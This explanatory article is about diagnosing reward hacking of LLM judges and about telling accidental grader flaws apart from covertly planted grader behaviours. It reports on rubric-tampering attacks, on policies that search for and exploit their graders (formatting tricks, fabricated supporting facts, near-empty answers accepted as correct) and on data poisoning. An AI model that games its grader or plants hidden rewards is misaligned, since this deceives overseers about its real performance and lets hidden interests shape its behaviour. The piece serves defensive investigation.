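# Telling Planted Grader Behaviors Apart from Ordinary Reward Hacking of Judges

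## What is being told apart, and why it matters

Large language models learn first from text and then, in most cases, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Answer keys or tests can score mathematics and programming, but advice and essays have no answer key, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score them. A familiar problem is reward hacking, in which the model being trained, called the policy, raises its score without improving its answers. Usually nobody intends this. But someone who writes or edits the scoring instructions could also secretly make the judge reward something they want, and the resulting model can look much the same. Anyone investigating a strange habit in a trained model has to tell these two cases apart.

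### How a judge trains a policy

The judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the judge passes or fails each criterion and the reward is the fraction passed. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied the method to medicine and science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt and labeled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. The grader consists of the judge, the rubric, the prompt template that joins them and any scoring code.

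Training repeats a cycle in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. Barber and Denain write in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI that the model learns from differences between the scores, so it learns nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same score.

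In an invented example, a lab buys a batch of purchasing-advice tasks and their rubrics from a vendor (an outside firm that supplies training material). Before training, the lab's model recommends a supplier called Norvane in 12% of its answers. After training, it does so in 31%, although nobody at the lab asked for that change.

Twelve percent is about one answer in eight. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt, and the judge gives 0.80 to the one that names Norvane and 0.70 to each of the others. The average is 0.7125, so the Norvane answer scores 0.0875 above average and the others score 0.0125 below. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to name Norvane, and training can repeat this small effect thousands of times. The 0.10 difference in score is the uplift, the rise in the judge's score from adding one feature to an otherwise equivalent answer.

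Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The score a judge gives, called the proxy reward, is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Bias is whatever the judge systematically rewards other than quality, and noise is random variation from one scoring to the next. The training program receives only the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as growth in average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls.

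That definition is a little strict. A policy that got better at purchasing advice while also drifting toward Norvane would not qualify, though a buyer could still reasonably complain. A larger problem is that nobody observes true quality directly. Norvane may really be the best choice more often than the old model recommended it. In that case the uplift belongs to the quality term and there is nothing to investigate, so someone who knows the suppliers should check this before anyone suggests a flaw, let alone a plant.

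### Four explanations

Suppose the check finds that Norvane is no better than its rivals. Then the judge has been rewarding the name itself, which could have happened in four ways.

The most ordinary possibility is an accidental flaw. Wang and colleagues collect examples from earlier rubric-based systems, including rewards for length, self-praise and a flattering tone. In the Norvane case, a criterion might ask for exact delivery terms when Norvane's is the only catalog entry in the task files that states them. The flaw might also be in the judge model rather than the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources because rewriting the prompt doesn't remove a bias that comes from the judge model, and changing the judge doesn't remove one that comes from the prompt.

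A grader can also reward preferences that its author holds openly or without noticing. For example, a rubric writer whose firm's house style favors short paragraphs and a firm recommendation at the end will reward both. The writer of the Norvane rubric might have spent ten years in a purchasing department that bought from Norvane, and might have written the model answers from memory. An investigator can easily mistake this kind of case for a plant, because both trace back to a named person and a deliberate sentence, but here the writer has not concealed anything.

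In a covert plant, someone secretly arranged for the grader to reward Norvane, and the policy learned that planted behavior. The motive here would be money, though writers on AI security worry more about secret loyalties, meaning models that covertly serve one person or group. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric edit that corrupts a judge has to look suspicious. They searched for wordings that preserved the judge's agreement with reference labels on a validation benchmark while lowering it on a different set of questions. The wordings they found read like normal refinements and cut accuracy on those other questions by as much as 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Models then trained on the judge's preferences picked up the shift. This laboratory result is not evidence that anyone has done this to a real developer, but it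 does mean that a good benchmark score cannot rule out tampering with a rubric.

The remaining explanation is that the policy itself has learned to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. Its behavior then looks purposeful even though no person supplied the purpose. For example, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also included a stray-looking block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned its way to an even number and answered 4.

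To measure the tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style while an authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies behaved shows how far the model follows the grader. Across checkpoints of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, that difference trended upward. It stayed small when the documents contrasted two authorities, neither of them the grader. Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. On one coding feature, the difference was 86 percentage points in that version and 33 in the unmodified model.

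The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that o3-lineage models with command-line access searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of samples on its reward-seeking tests. But searching for the grader is different from hacking it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reasoning about reward and oversight increased over part of o3's training, while the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low.

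So a policy might write in its reasoning that the grader seems to favor Norvane, and might even word its recommendations to suit. That transcript is evidence about the policy and explains why its behavior looks purposeful. It doesn't show whether the judge rewarded Norvane because of a flaw, a preference or a planted behavior.

### Cause and intent

Investigators tend to confuse the question of what caused the behavior with the question of whether anyone intended the result and hid it. The lab can answer the first through experiments, such as scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the supplier's name, removing a criterion and retraining, or trying a different judge. Rescoring can't establish intent or concealment.

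Experiments by Wang and colleagues show why. To study reward hacking under controlled conditions, they gave a policy its normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or an answer praising itself. They added the bonus deliberately to imitate judges' accidental biases. With the word and self-praise bonuses, the total score kept rising on both datasets while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. An investigator with only those training curves would have very little evidence of whether the bonus was planted, because the update receives only the score, not the reason it is high. What a reward favors gives some indirect evidence of intent, since a bonus for one company's name is less likely to be accidental than a bonus for long answers.

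Finding the person who made the edit may not settle the question either. In the study by Ding and colleagues, a language model rewrote the rubrics using lists of cases that the judge had supposedly got wrong. In some of those cases the judge had been right, and the researchers had flipped the labels. The rewriting model had no information about the flips and edited the rubric as if to improve it. A human contractor could likewise edit the Norvane rubric in good faith, using a list of "judge errors" that someone else had doctored, and truthfully deny any wrongdoing when the lab questioned him.

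Investigators therefore need evidence about intent from people and artifacts as well as from scores, including who wrote the criterion, which examples they worked from, who approved it, and who stood to gain. Such records may not exist. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues for tamper-proof tracking of all training data, which its author suspects frontier companies do not yet do.

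### Who can alter a grader

Quite a few people can plant a behavior in a grader. The developer's own staff write the prompt template and the scoring code, and they can change a purchased rubric after it arrives, so the rubric used in training may differ from the one the vendor delivered. The vendor and its contractors can alter the rubric before delivery. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors often hire outside experts, such as management consultants and designers, to write the criteria. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed wondered how anyone makes sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs", in which case an LLM would also shape the criteria. The company that supplies the judge model can also influence grading in ways that inspecting the rubric won't reveal.

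Intruders are plausible attackers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese digest of American reporting, mentions a March 2026 supply-chain attack that affected Mercor, one of the largest vendors, after which Meta suspended its work with the firm. It does not mention any tampering with graders. Forethought's list of possible attackers also includes a misaligned AI system, acting alone or with people.

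More people now handle a grader because developers buy so much of their training material. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at vendors and labs about the trade in environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practice. Vendors often sell environments together with tasks and graders. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared license, so vendors have good reason to sell one product to several labs. Buyers expect graders to arrive with flaws. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations."

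The trade has grown during 2026. An executive at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*) that more than half of the firm's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, according to 茄子. It bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*) and raised money at a $20 billion valuation in November (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

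### What turns on the answer

If the Norvane reward was an accident, the lab fixes the criterion, tells the vendor and retrains the model, because a new rubric doesn't undo what the model learned from the old one. If somebody planted the reward, the lab has to do all of this, plus the larger job of checking everything else that person handled for other planted rewards, including rewards for behavior that nobody has noticed yet. It also has to consider whether to tell other labs, which may have bought the same tasks under a shared license, and customers, who may have placed orders on the model's advice.

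Falsely accusing a data vendor of planting grader behaviors can harm both the vendor and people who had no part in the matter. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI model companies, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so a rumor among a handful of buyers could seriously damage a firm of that type and the people it pays. A lab can stop buying from a vendor without accusing anyone. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that model developers now test purchased data by training with and without it, and that they blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. Developers can make that judgment about quality without knowing anyone's motives.

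A false accusation can also leave the fault in place. If the bias is in the judge model, the lab can dismiss the vendor, hire another, and see Norvane's share climb again. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the lab mistakes a planted behavior for an accident, it fixes one line of the rubric, and the person who wrote that line keeps delivering others.

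## Tracing a behavior to the judge that rewarded it

Before a lab can ask whether anyone intended a behavior, it has to find the reward that produced it. The search starts with cheap measurements on existing records and ends with an expensive experiment:

1. Measure how often the behavior occurs in each model version and each context.
2. Compare answers that show the behavior with answers to the same task that don't.
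3. Compute the uplift for each reward signal separately.
4. Rescore the same answers to find out how much of the difference is noise.
5. Change the suspected feature, leave the content alone, and score the answers again.
6. Remove the reward and retrain, if the budget allows.

Two accounts from April 2026 show most of this work on real models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* follows a rise in creature words through several generations of ChatGPT. Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* examines a small research model whose score on a factual quiz jumped from about 5% to about 95%, although its answers were no more accurate.

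### Measuring the rate

A raw count of an odd phrase means little without a comparison. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of stock phrases that chatbots overuse, recommends comparing a suspect word against a baseline from the same genre and checking whether it recurs across comparable contexts.

In the invented Norvane case, the lab should therefore give the same prompts to the versions of the model from before and after training. If it compared customer traffic from two months instead, a rise might only mean that more people were asking about the goods Norvane sells. With 1,000 answers from each version, the rise from 12% to 31% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the lab could safely treat it as real. It should then break the rate down by product category, language and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message).

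Checkpoints saved during training help show when the behavior began. Wang and colleagues knew exactly which bonus they had added, so they could compare biased scores with clean ones. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step where both the gap between those scores and the share of high-scoring answers using the shortcut had passed set thresholds. A lab investigating a real case has no clean score to compare, but it can still plot how often the behavior occurs and check which grader was running when the rate began to climb.

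### Comparing answers to the same task

Comparing the average score of answers that name Norvane with the average of the rest can mislead, because the policy may name Norvane more often on easy tasks. Suppose the lab has 100 answers to easy tasks, which average 0.80, and 100 answers to hard tasks, which average 0.60. The policy names Norvane in 40 of the easy answers and 10 of the hard ones. Even if the judge ignores the name, the Norvane answers will average 0.76 and the others 0.68.

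Comparing answers within each task removes this error:

uplift = average over tasks of (mean score with the feature − mean score without it)

Only tasks that produced both kinds of answer count. The within-task difference is also the one that training acts on.

The total reward often combines several signals, for example a rubric score, a reward for tone and a penalty for length. The lab should compute uplift for each signal separately. If the rubric judge scores Norvane answers 0.10 higher than other answers and the other signals show no difference, the lab can narrow its search to that judge, its rubric and its prompt.

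Tracing a behavior to the judge that rewarded it is only possible with the right training records. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging every rollout (one complete attempt at a task) with its full text, the reward from each component, and flags for behaviors of interest, so that people can answer new questions about old runs. In Nautiyal's *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), the training logs held hashes (short fingerprints of the text) instead of the full text, so part of the analysis had to use newly generated answers in place of the ones that had trained the model.

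Two answers to the same task can still differ in other ways. The answers that name Norvane may also be longer, more decisive, or more likely to quote a delivery date. If they score higher in existing rollouts, the lab knows where to look, but it has to edit an answer and score it again to find out what the judge is responding to.

### The creature words

OpenAI first clearly saw the problem in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the absolute rates, which were presumably small, and it did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

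A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the rate down by context. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin." The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

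That is a fair inference about fashion, but the concentration alone doesn't show that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy chatbot might ask more questions about fantasy games, and a prompt that asks for playful language will produce some goblins without any reward for them. Comparing outputs within the same task addresses both possibilities. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with positive uplift for the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

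That figure counts the datasets in which the difference was positive, but doesn't measure how large the differences were. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets, the corresponding figures for its other rewards, or whether the Nerdy reward came from a language model with a rubric or some other kind of scorer. The evidence is enough to identify the reward as a possible cause, but an outside reader can't calculate how strong its effect was.

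The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't by itself explain goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared over training in samples with and without the prompt. The rate was much lower without the prompt, but both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the style had transferred from one setting to the other.

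It also described how later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating example answers. If those examples included goblin-filled answers that had earned a high reward for playfulness, the next model would mention goblins more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin." Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

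OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction barred mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant to the user's request.

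### The run that took off

Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions, not looking for reward hacking. The project had 16 runs, with four base models each trained on four mixtures of rewards. One of the rewards came from a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with reference answers. The judge's instructions were the long grading template that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The same judge also scored the models on SimpleQA itself, which was held out from training.

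Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, the small open model Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone. Its SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% in the same period. The other three base models trained on the same reward, and their scores did not jump this way.

Su checked the judge by searching each response for the reference answer or its significant words. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, the judge marked 47 of the model's responses correct (31.3%), but only 10 responses (6.7%) contained the reference answer. Su reports that 85% of the accepted responses (40 of 47) lacked it. (The summary at the top of the post describes the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct. In the table it is a share of all responses, which is consistent with the 85% figure.)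 The untrained model included the reference in 8.0% of its responses, so training had not improved its knowledge of the answers.

Text search is a crude check because a response can mention the right name while asserting the wrong one, or give the right answer in other words. For the untrained model, the judge's figure was 5.3%, lower than the text search's. But errors of that size can't produce a gap of nearly 25 points, and the same model showed an even larger gap on HotpotQA, where the judge accepted 50.7% of responses and 16.0% contained the reference.

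The 95% on the training curve is hard to reconcile with the 31.3% in the table. Su describes the table as a fixed 150-question sample taken at the end of training and calls it the cleaner snapshot, but doesn't explain the difference. Sampling error can't account for it, since the standard error on 150 questions is below 4 points. The score might have fallen late in the run, or the two evaluations might have used different settings. Su ran the later checks on the snapshot, so the finding that the judge accepted wrong answers doesn't depend on the curve. But those checks explain only the 31.3% score, and the responses behind the 95% peak may have exploited the judge in some further way that nobody examined.

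### Ruling out noise

Su measured the judge's noise by running it five more times on the same responses. The SimpleQA scores ranged from 32.0% to 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the HotpotQA scores were about as steady. Between 95% and 97% of responses got the same grade all five times.

Not every judge is this consistent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three scorings of the same 312 outputs agreed exactly on only 68.6% of them. Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays nearly the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and the total score moved by about a point while the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A lab should report agreement on individual answers as well as the average, because the policy learns from individual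 scores.

Rescoring can rule out chance as the explanation for a score, but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models grading essays, notes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." In that audit, much of the variation between repeated scores came from the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero made the judges more consistent but hardly changed how harsh or lenient they were. Su's five reruns likewise showed that GPT-4o reliably accepted these responses, but not why it accepted them.

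### Changing the format and keeping the content

Responses from the unusual run were longer than those from other runs and full of headers, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% contained a third-level header, against at most 22% in any other run. To test whether the judge rewarded this style, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to existing responses without changing the underlying answers, then had the same judge score them again. A second round used a different reformatter, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are separate models.

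| Qwen3-4B version | Test | Original score | After GPT-4o reformatting | After the second reformatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

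When GPT-4o reformatted the answers, the unaffected models' scores rose by 7 to 12 points. These models had never exploited the judge, so this suggests that GPT-4o favors structured answers in general. Su adds that the unusual model's score barely changed because the model had already found the style the judge scored highest, and that its high scores came entirely from its formatting.

The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. The unusual model lost a little in three of its four tests, but on SimpleQA with GPT-4o reformatting it gained 10.0 points, nearly as much as the others. Adding headers and bullets to the untrained model's answers brought it to only 17.3% with one reformatter and 20.0% with the other, when it should have come close to 31.3% if formatting fully explained the score. Something else probably contributed, and a likely candidate is the "Key context"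 section, which appeared in 55% of the unusual model's HotpotQA responses and at most 13% of any other run's. Su counts these sections as formatting but also describes them as fabricated. Invented supporting facts are content, and they might well persuade a judge that a wrong answer is right.

The reformatting model may also have changed the content. GPT-4o has far more factual knowledge than a small model like Qwen3-4B, and it may replace a wrong date with the right one while tidying up an answer. The judge would then be correct to raise the score. Su instructed the reformatter not to change the answers, but reports no check that they stayed the same. On SimpleQA, the untrained model went from 8 accepted responses to 26 after reformatting, so someone could check the newly accepted ones by reading them in an afternoon or running the same text search on the reformatted versions.

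When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it can change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which are trained to score answers. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The reward model they tested should penalize typos and ignore the first letter. But when GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change the first letter, it also corrected the typos without being asked. Comparing the originals with the rewrites therefore made it look as though the reward model gave reviews lower scores for beginning with a vowel.

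Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. If an answer lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, and the estimated uplift is the difference in score between the two rewrites. A corrected typo, for example, appears in both rewrites, so its effect cancels. In the film-review experiment, this brought the estimated effect of the first letter close to zero, as it should be. Rewriting twice is also cheap, at roughly $60 for 25,000 reviews.

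The method assumes that the rewriting model makes the same unwanted changes whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of the feature. Neither assumption is certain in a case like Su's, since a model might add facts when it adds headers but leave the facts unchanged when it removes them. Even so, if GPT-4o had corrected a date while adding headers, the correction would probably have stayed when it removed them, and comparing the two rewrites would have come much closer to measuring the effect of the headers alone.

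*RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding biases in reward models, keeps a suspected bias only if it meets two conditions. The suspected cause must pass a test that changes the feature in both directions, and the reward model's preference must disagree with a human's. Without the human judgment, a lab could call a reward model biased when it is rewarding real quality.

In the Norvane case, the lab could add or remove the exact delivery terms in existing recommendations without changing the supplier or the reasoning. If the 0.10 uplift appears only when the delivery terms are present, the judge is probably responding to them, and Norvane benefits because its catalog entry happens to state them. Replacing the supplier's name is a separate test that helps show which supplier the reward favors.

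### Removing the reward and retraining

All of this shows what the judge rewards, but it doesn't quite show that the reward caused the policy's behavior, because a behavior can have more than one source. The direct test is to retrain the policy without the reward and see whether the behavior still appears.

Nautiyal did a version of this with a behavior of known origin. The policy, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, received a bonus during reinforcement learning for answering one nonsense word with another. In earlier runs with a closely matched setup, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rollouts that had received the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced the rewarded word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts had no effect in any of them.

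The control matters as much as the result, because any retraining changes a model somewhat. A second source of the behavior can also make the result harder to interpret. In this experiment, a short round of supervised fine-tuning had introduced the association before reinforcement learning began, and in one of the three runs the behavior still appeared on about 65% of test prompts after the rewarded rollouts were removed. A lab that saw the behavior persist at that level after removing a faulty reward might wrongly conclude that the reward had not contributed to it.

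Retraining one model is not enough, either. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced models that showed the behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. If the Norvane lab retrained once and the share of Norvane recommendations fell from 31% to 20%, it could not be sure that the new rubric caused the drop. It would need several runs with the criterion and several without, which few labs would pay for with a large model. A smaller model is a reasonable substitute, as long as it also learns the behavior.

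Some methods take less compute because they avoid retraining. They use gradients, the adjustments that each rollout made to the model's parameters, to estimate which rollouts taught the behavior. Nautiyal found that a control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, with no information about the behavior, matched or beat the best of these methods in two of three runs, although the methods picked out the relevant steps at more than four times the rate of chance. This is one independent researcher's work on one small model and one artificial word, so it doesn't show that the methods can't work. It is still a good reason not to accuse anyone based only on the output of such a method.

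Neither of the April cases includes a clean retraining test. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, and reports no model trained with only one of these changes. Su replaced the long grading template with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the answer matches the reference, but also lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to 0. Su reports that many later runs showed no reward hacking but doesn't say how many, and the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old judge. If that was the true rate and the new judge were no better, 16 more runs would still all look normal about 36% of the time. It would take nearly 50 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

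### Why a cause doesn't settle intent

OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly." There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the tracing could not have shown it. If an employee had deliberately added a bonus for goblins to the Nerdy reward, the words would still have clustered under the Nerdy prompt, the same reward would have stood out in the comparison, and mentions of goblins would have spread into later fine-tuning data in the same way.

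Accident is the natural explanation for the goblins because of facts outside the trace. Nobody benefits when a chatbot mentions a goblin, and a prompt that asks for playful language offers an innocent explanation for why a scorer would give such mentions higher scores.

Without that background, the evidence could suggest that someone planted the behavior. A word appears 78 times as often under one system prompt, becomes more common over several model generations, and then turns up in a model that never launched with that prompt. People expect a planted behavior to be concentrated, tied to a context and persistent, and the creature words were all three. OpenAI's account explains each of these features without anyone having planted the words. They clustered under one prompt because the reward applied only there, and they probably persisted because model outputs ended up in later training data.

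Experiments prompted by the OpenAI case support this reading. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviors, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant," the goblin mentions spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, they stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training. Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal state from its default. Behaviors trained under prompts that shifted it further tended to spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they tested. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over exactly to training with a judge.

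So the same training can produce a behavior that appears everywhere or one that seems to depend on a particular context, depending on which prompt was used. Earlier training also matters. Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness as the gap between the behavior's rate under its training prompt and its average rate under other prompts. For goblins the gap was 63.5 points, but it shrank to 4.8 when the model had already learned the behavior without a system prompt. An investigator who finds a behavior confined to one context has learned something about how the model was trained, but needs separate tests to determine whether that context is a planted trigger.

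Su's case looks innocent for similar reasons. The judge's preference for headers benefits nobody, and the grading template came from a public evaluation. Neither fact came from the reformatting test, because reformatting would have raised the unaffected models' scores even if someone had secretly edited the template to favor headers.

For the Norvane lab, a successful trace might end with one criterion in one rubric and an uplift of 0.10. That would justify removing the criterion. But the lab can't dismiss the question of intent as easily as OpenAI could with its goblins, because a supplier makes money when a model recommends it.

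## Why exploited judges are usually flawed by accident

An investigator who finds that a model has exploited its judge should start by assuming that the judge's flaw is accidental. Judges make many systematic errors even when nobody has tampered with them, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding those errors. This assumption is based on how often such flaws are accidental, so it can be wrong in a particular case. The evidence for it is also much stronger for some kinds of reward than for others.

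### Biases that nobody put there

Researchers have cataloged the biases of language-model judges for several years. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarizes work showing that judges favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that a preference for bulleted lists and other formatting can dominate a verdict even when the content stays the same. Judges that read images as well as text are also biased. In the *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests, padding an answer without changing its meaning affected their verdicts even more than swapping the order of two answers.

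Policies find these weaknesses on their own. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to continue conversations realistically, using a small open model as the judge. The policies learned to write far too much, reaffirm details that nobody had questioned, ask needless questions, repeat recent turns word for word, and offer several possible replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, which led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that they could not afford to train against.

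A policy doesn't have to find a weakness often to learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which tries to predict such exploits before training begins, gives an example. Suppose a policy gives a certain kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of those answers. One response in 250 then earns undeserved reward, which is about one per training step in that study's setup. Over 300 steps the policy gets about 300 such rewards, roughly the number at which a policy had exploited a judge the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable.

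In the invented Norvane case, the model already recommended Norvane in 12% of its answers before training, so a small uplift would have had plenty of answers to affect, whether it was accidental or planted.

### Credit for almost nothing

Some judges give full credit to answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had a reference answer to compare each one with.

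The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The commercial models accepted fewer, at 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Some results were much worse than these averages. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as correct 57.7% of the time.

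Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted few empty answers and otherwise judged well, but the 32- and 72-billion models accepted more. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72-billion model's error rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. A large judge may be solving the problem itself and then crediting the response with its own solution, though this result alone doesn't establish that.

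Newer open models still have the weakness. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried the same ten strings on Qwen3-30B, and at least one won credit on 79% to 98% of test items, depending on the dataset. This is an easier standard than the earlier averages, because one success in ten counts. The researchers also trained policies against this judge without giving the policies any strings to copy. In 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another, the policy collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. After they fine-tuned the judge to reject such answers, none of the 20 runs collapsed.

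The ten runs on each dataset used different random seeds, so the same unmodified judge led to an exploit in only some runs. A lab that sees a strange behavior in one training run but not the next shouldn't infer that somebody changed the grader in between.

### Training against a rubric

Those experiments all used questions with known answers. Requests for purchasing advice don't have known answers, so studies of rubric-based training are closer to the Norvane case.

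Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but their scores played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and checked how many of them all three outside judges rejected:

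exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the policy's newly gained credit was for criteria that all three outside judges marked as unmet. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields, with no upward trend.

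The researchers sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related topic or idea in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. These seem to be general weaknesses of judges that apply rubrics, so it is not surprising to find one of them in a vendor's grader.

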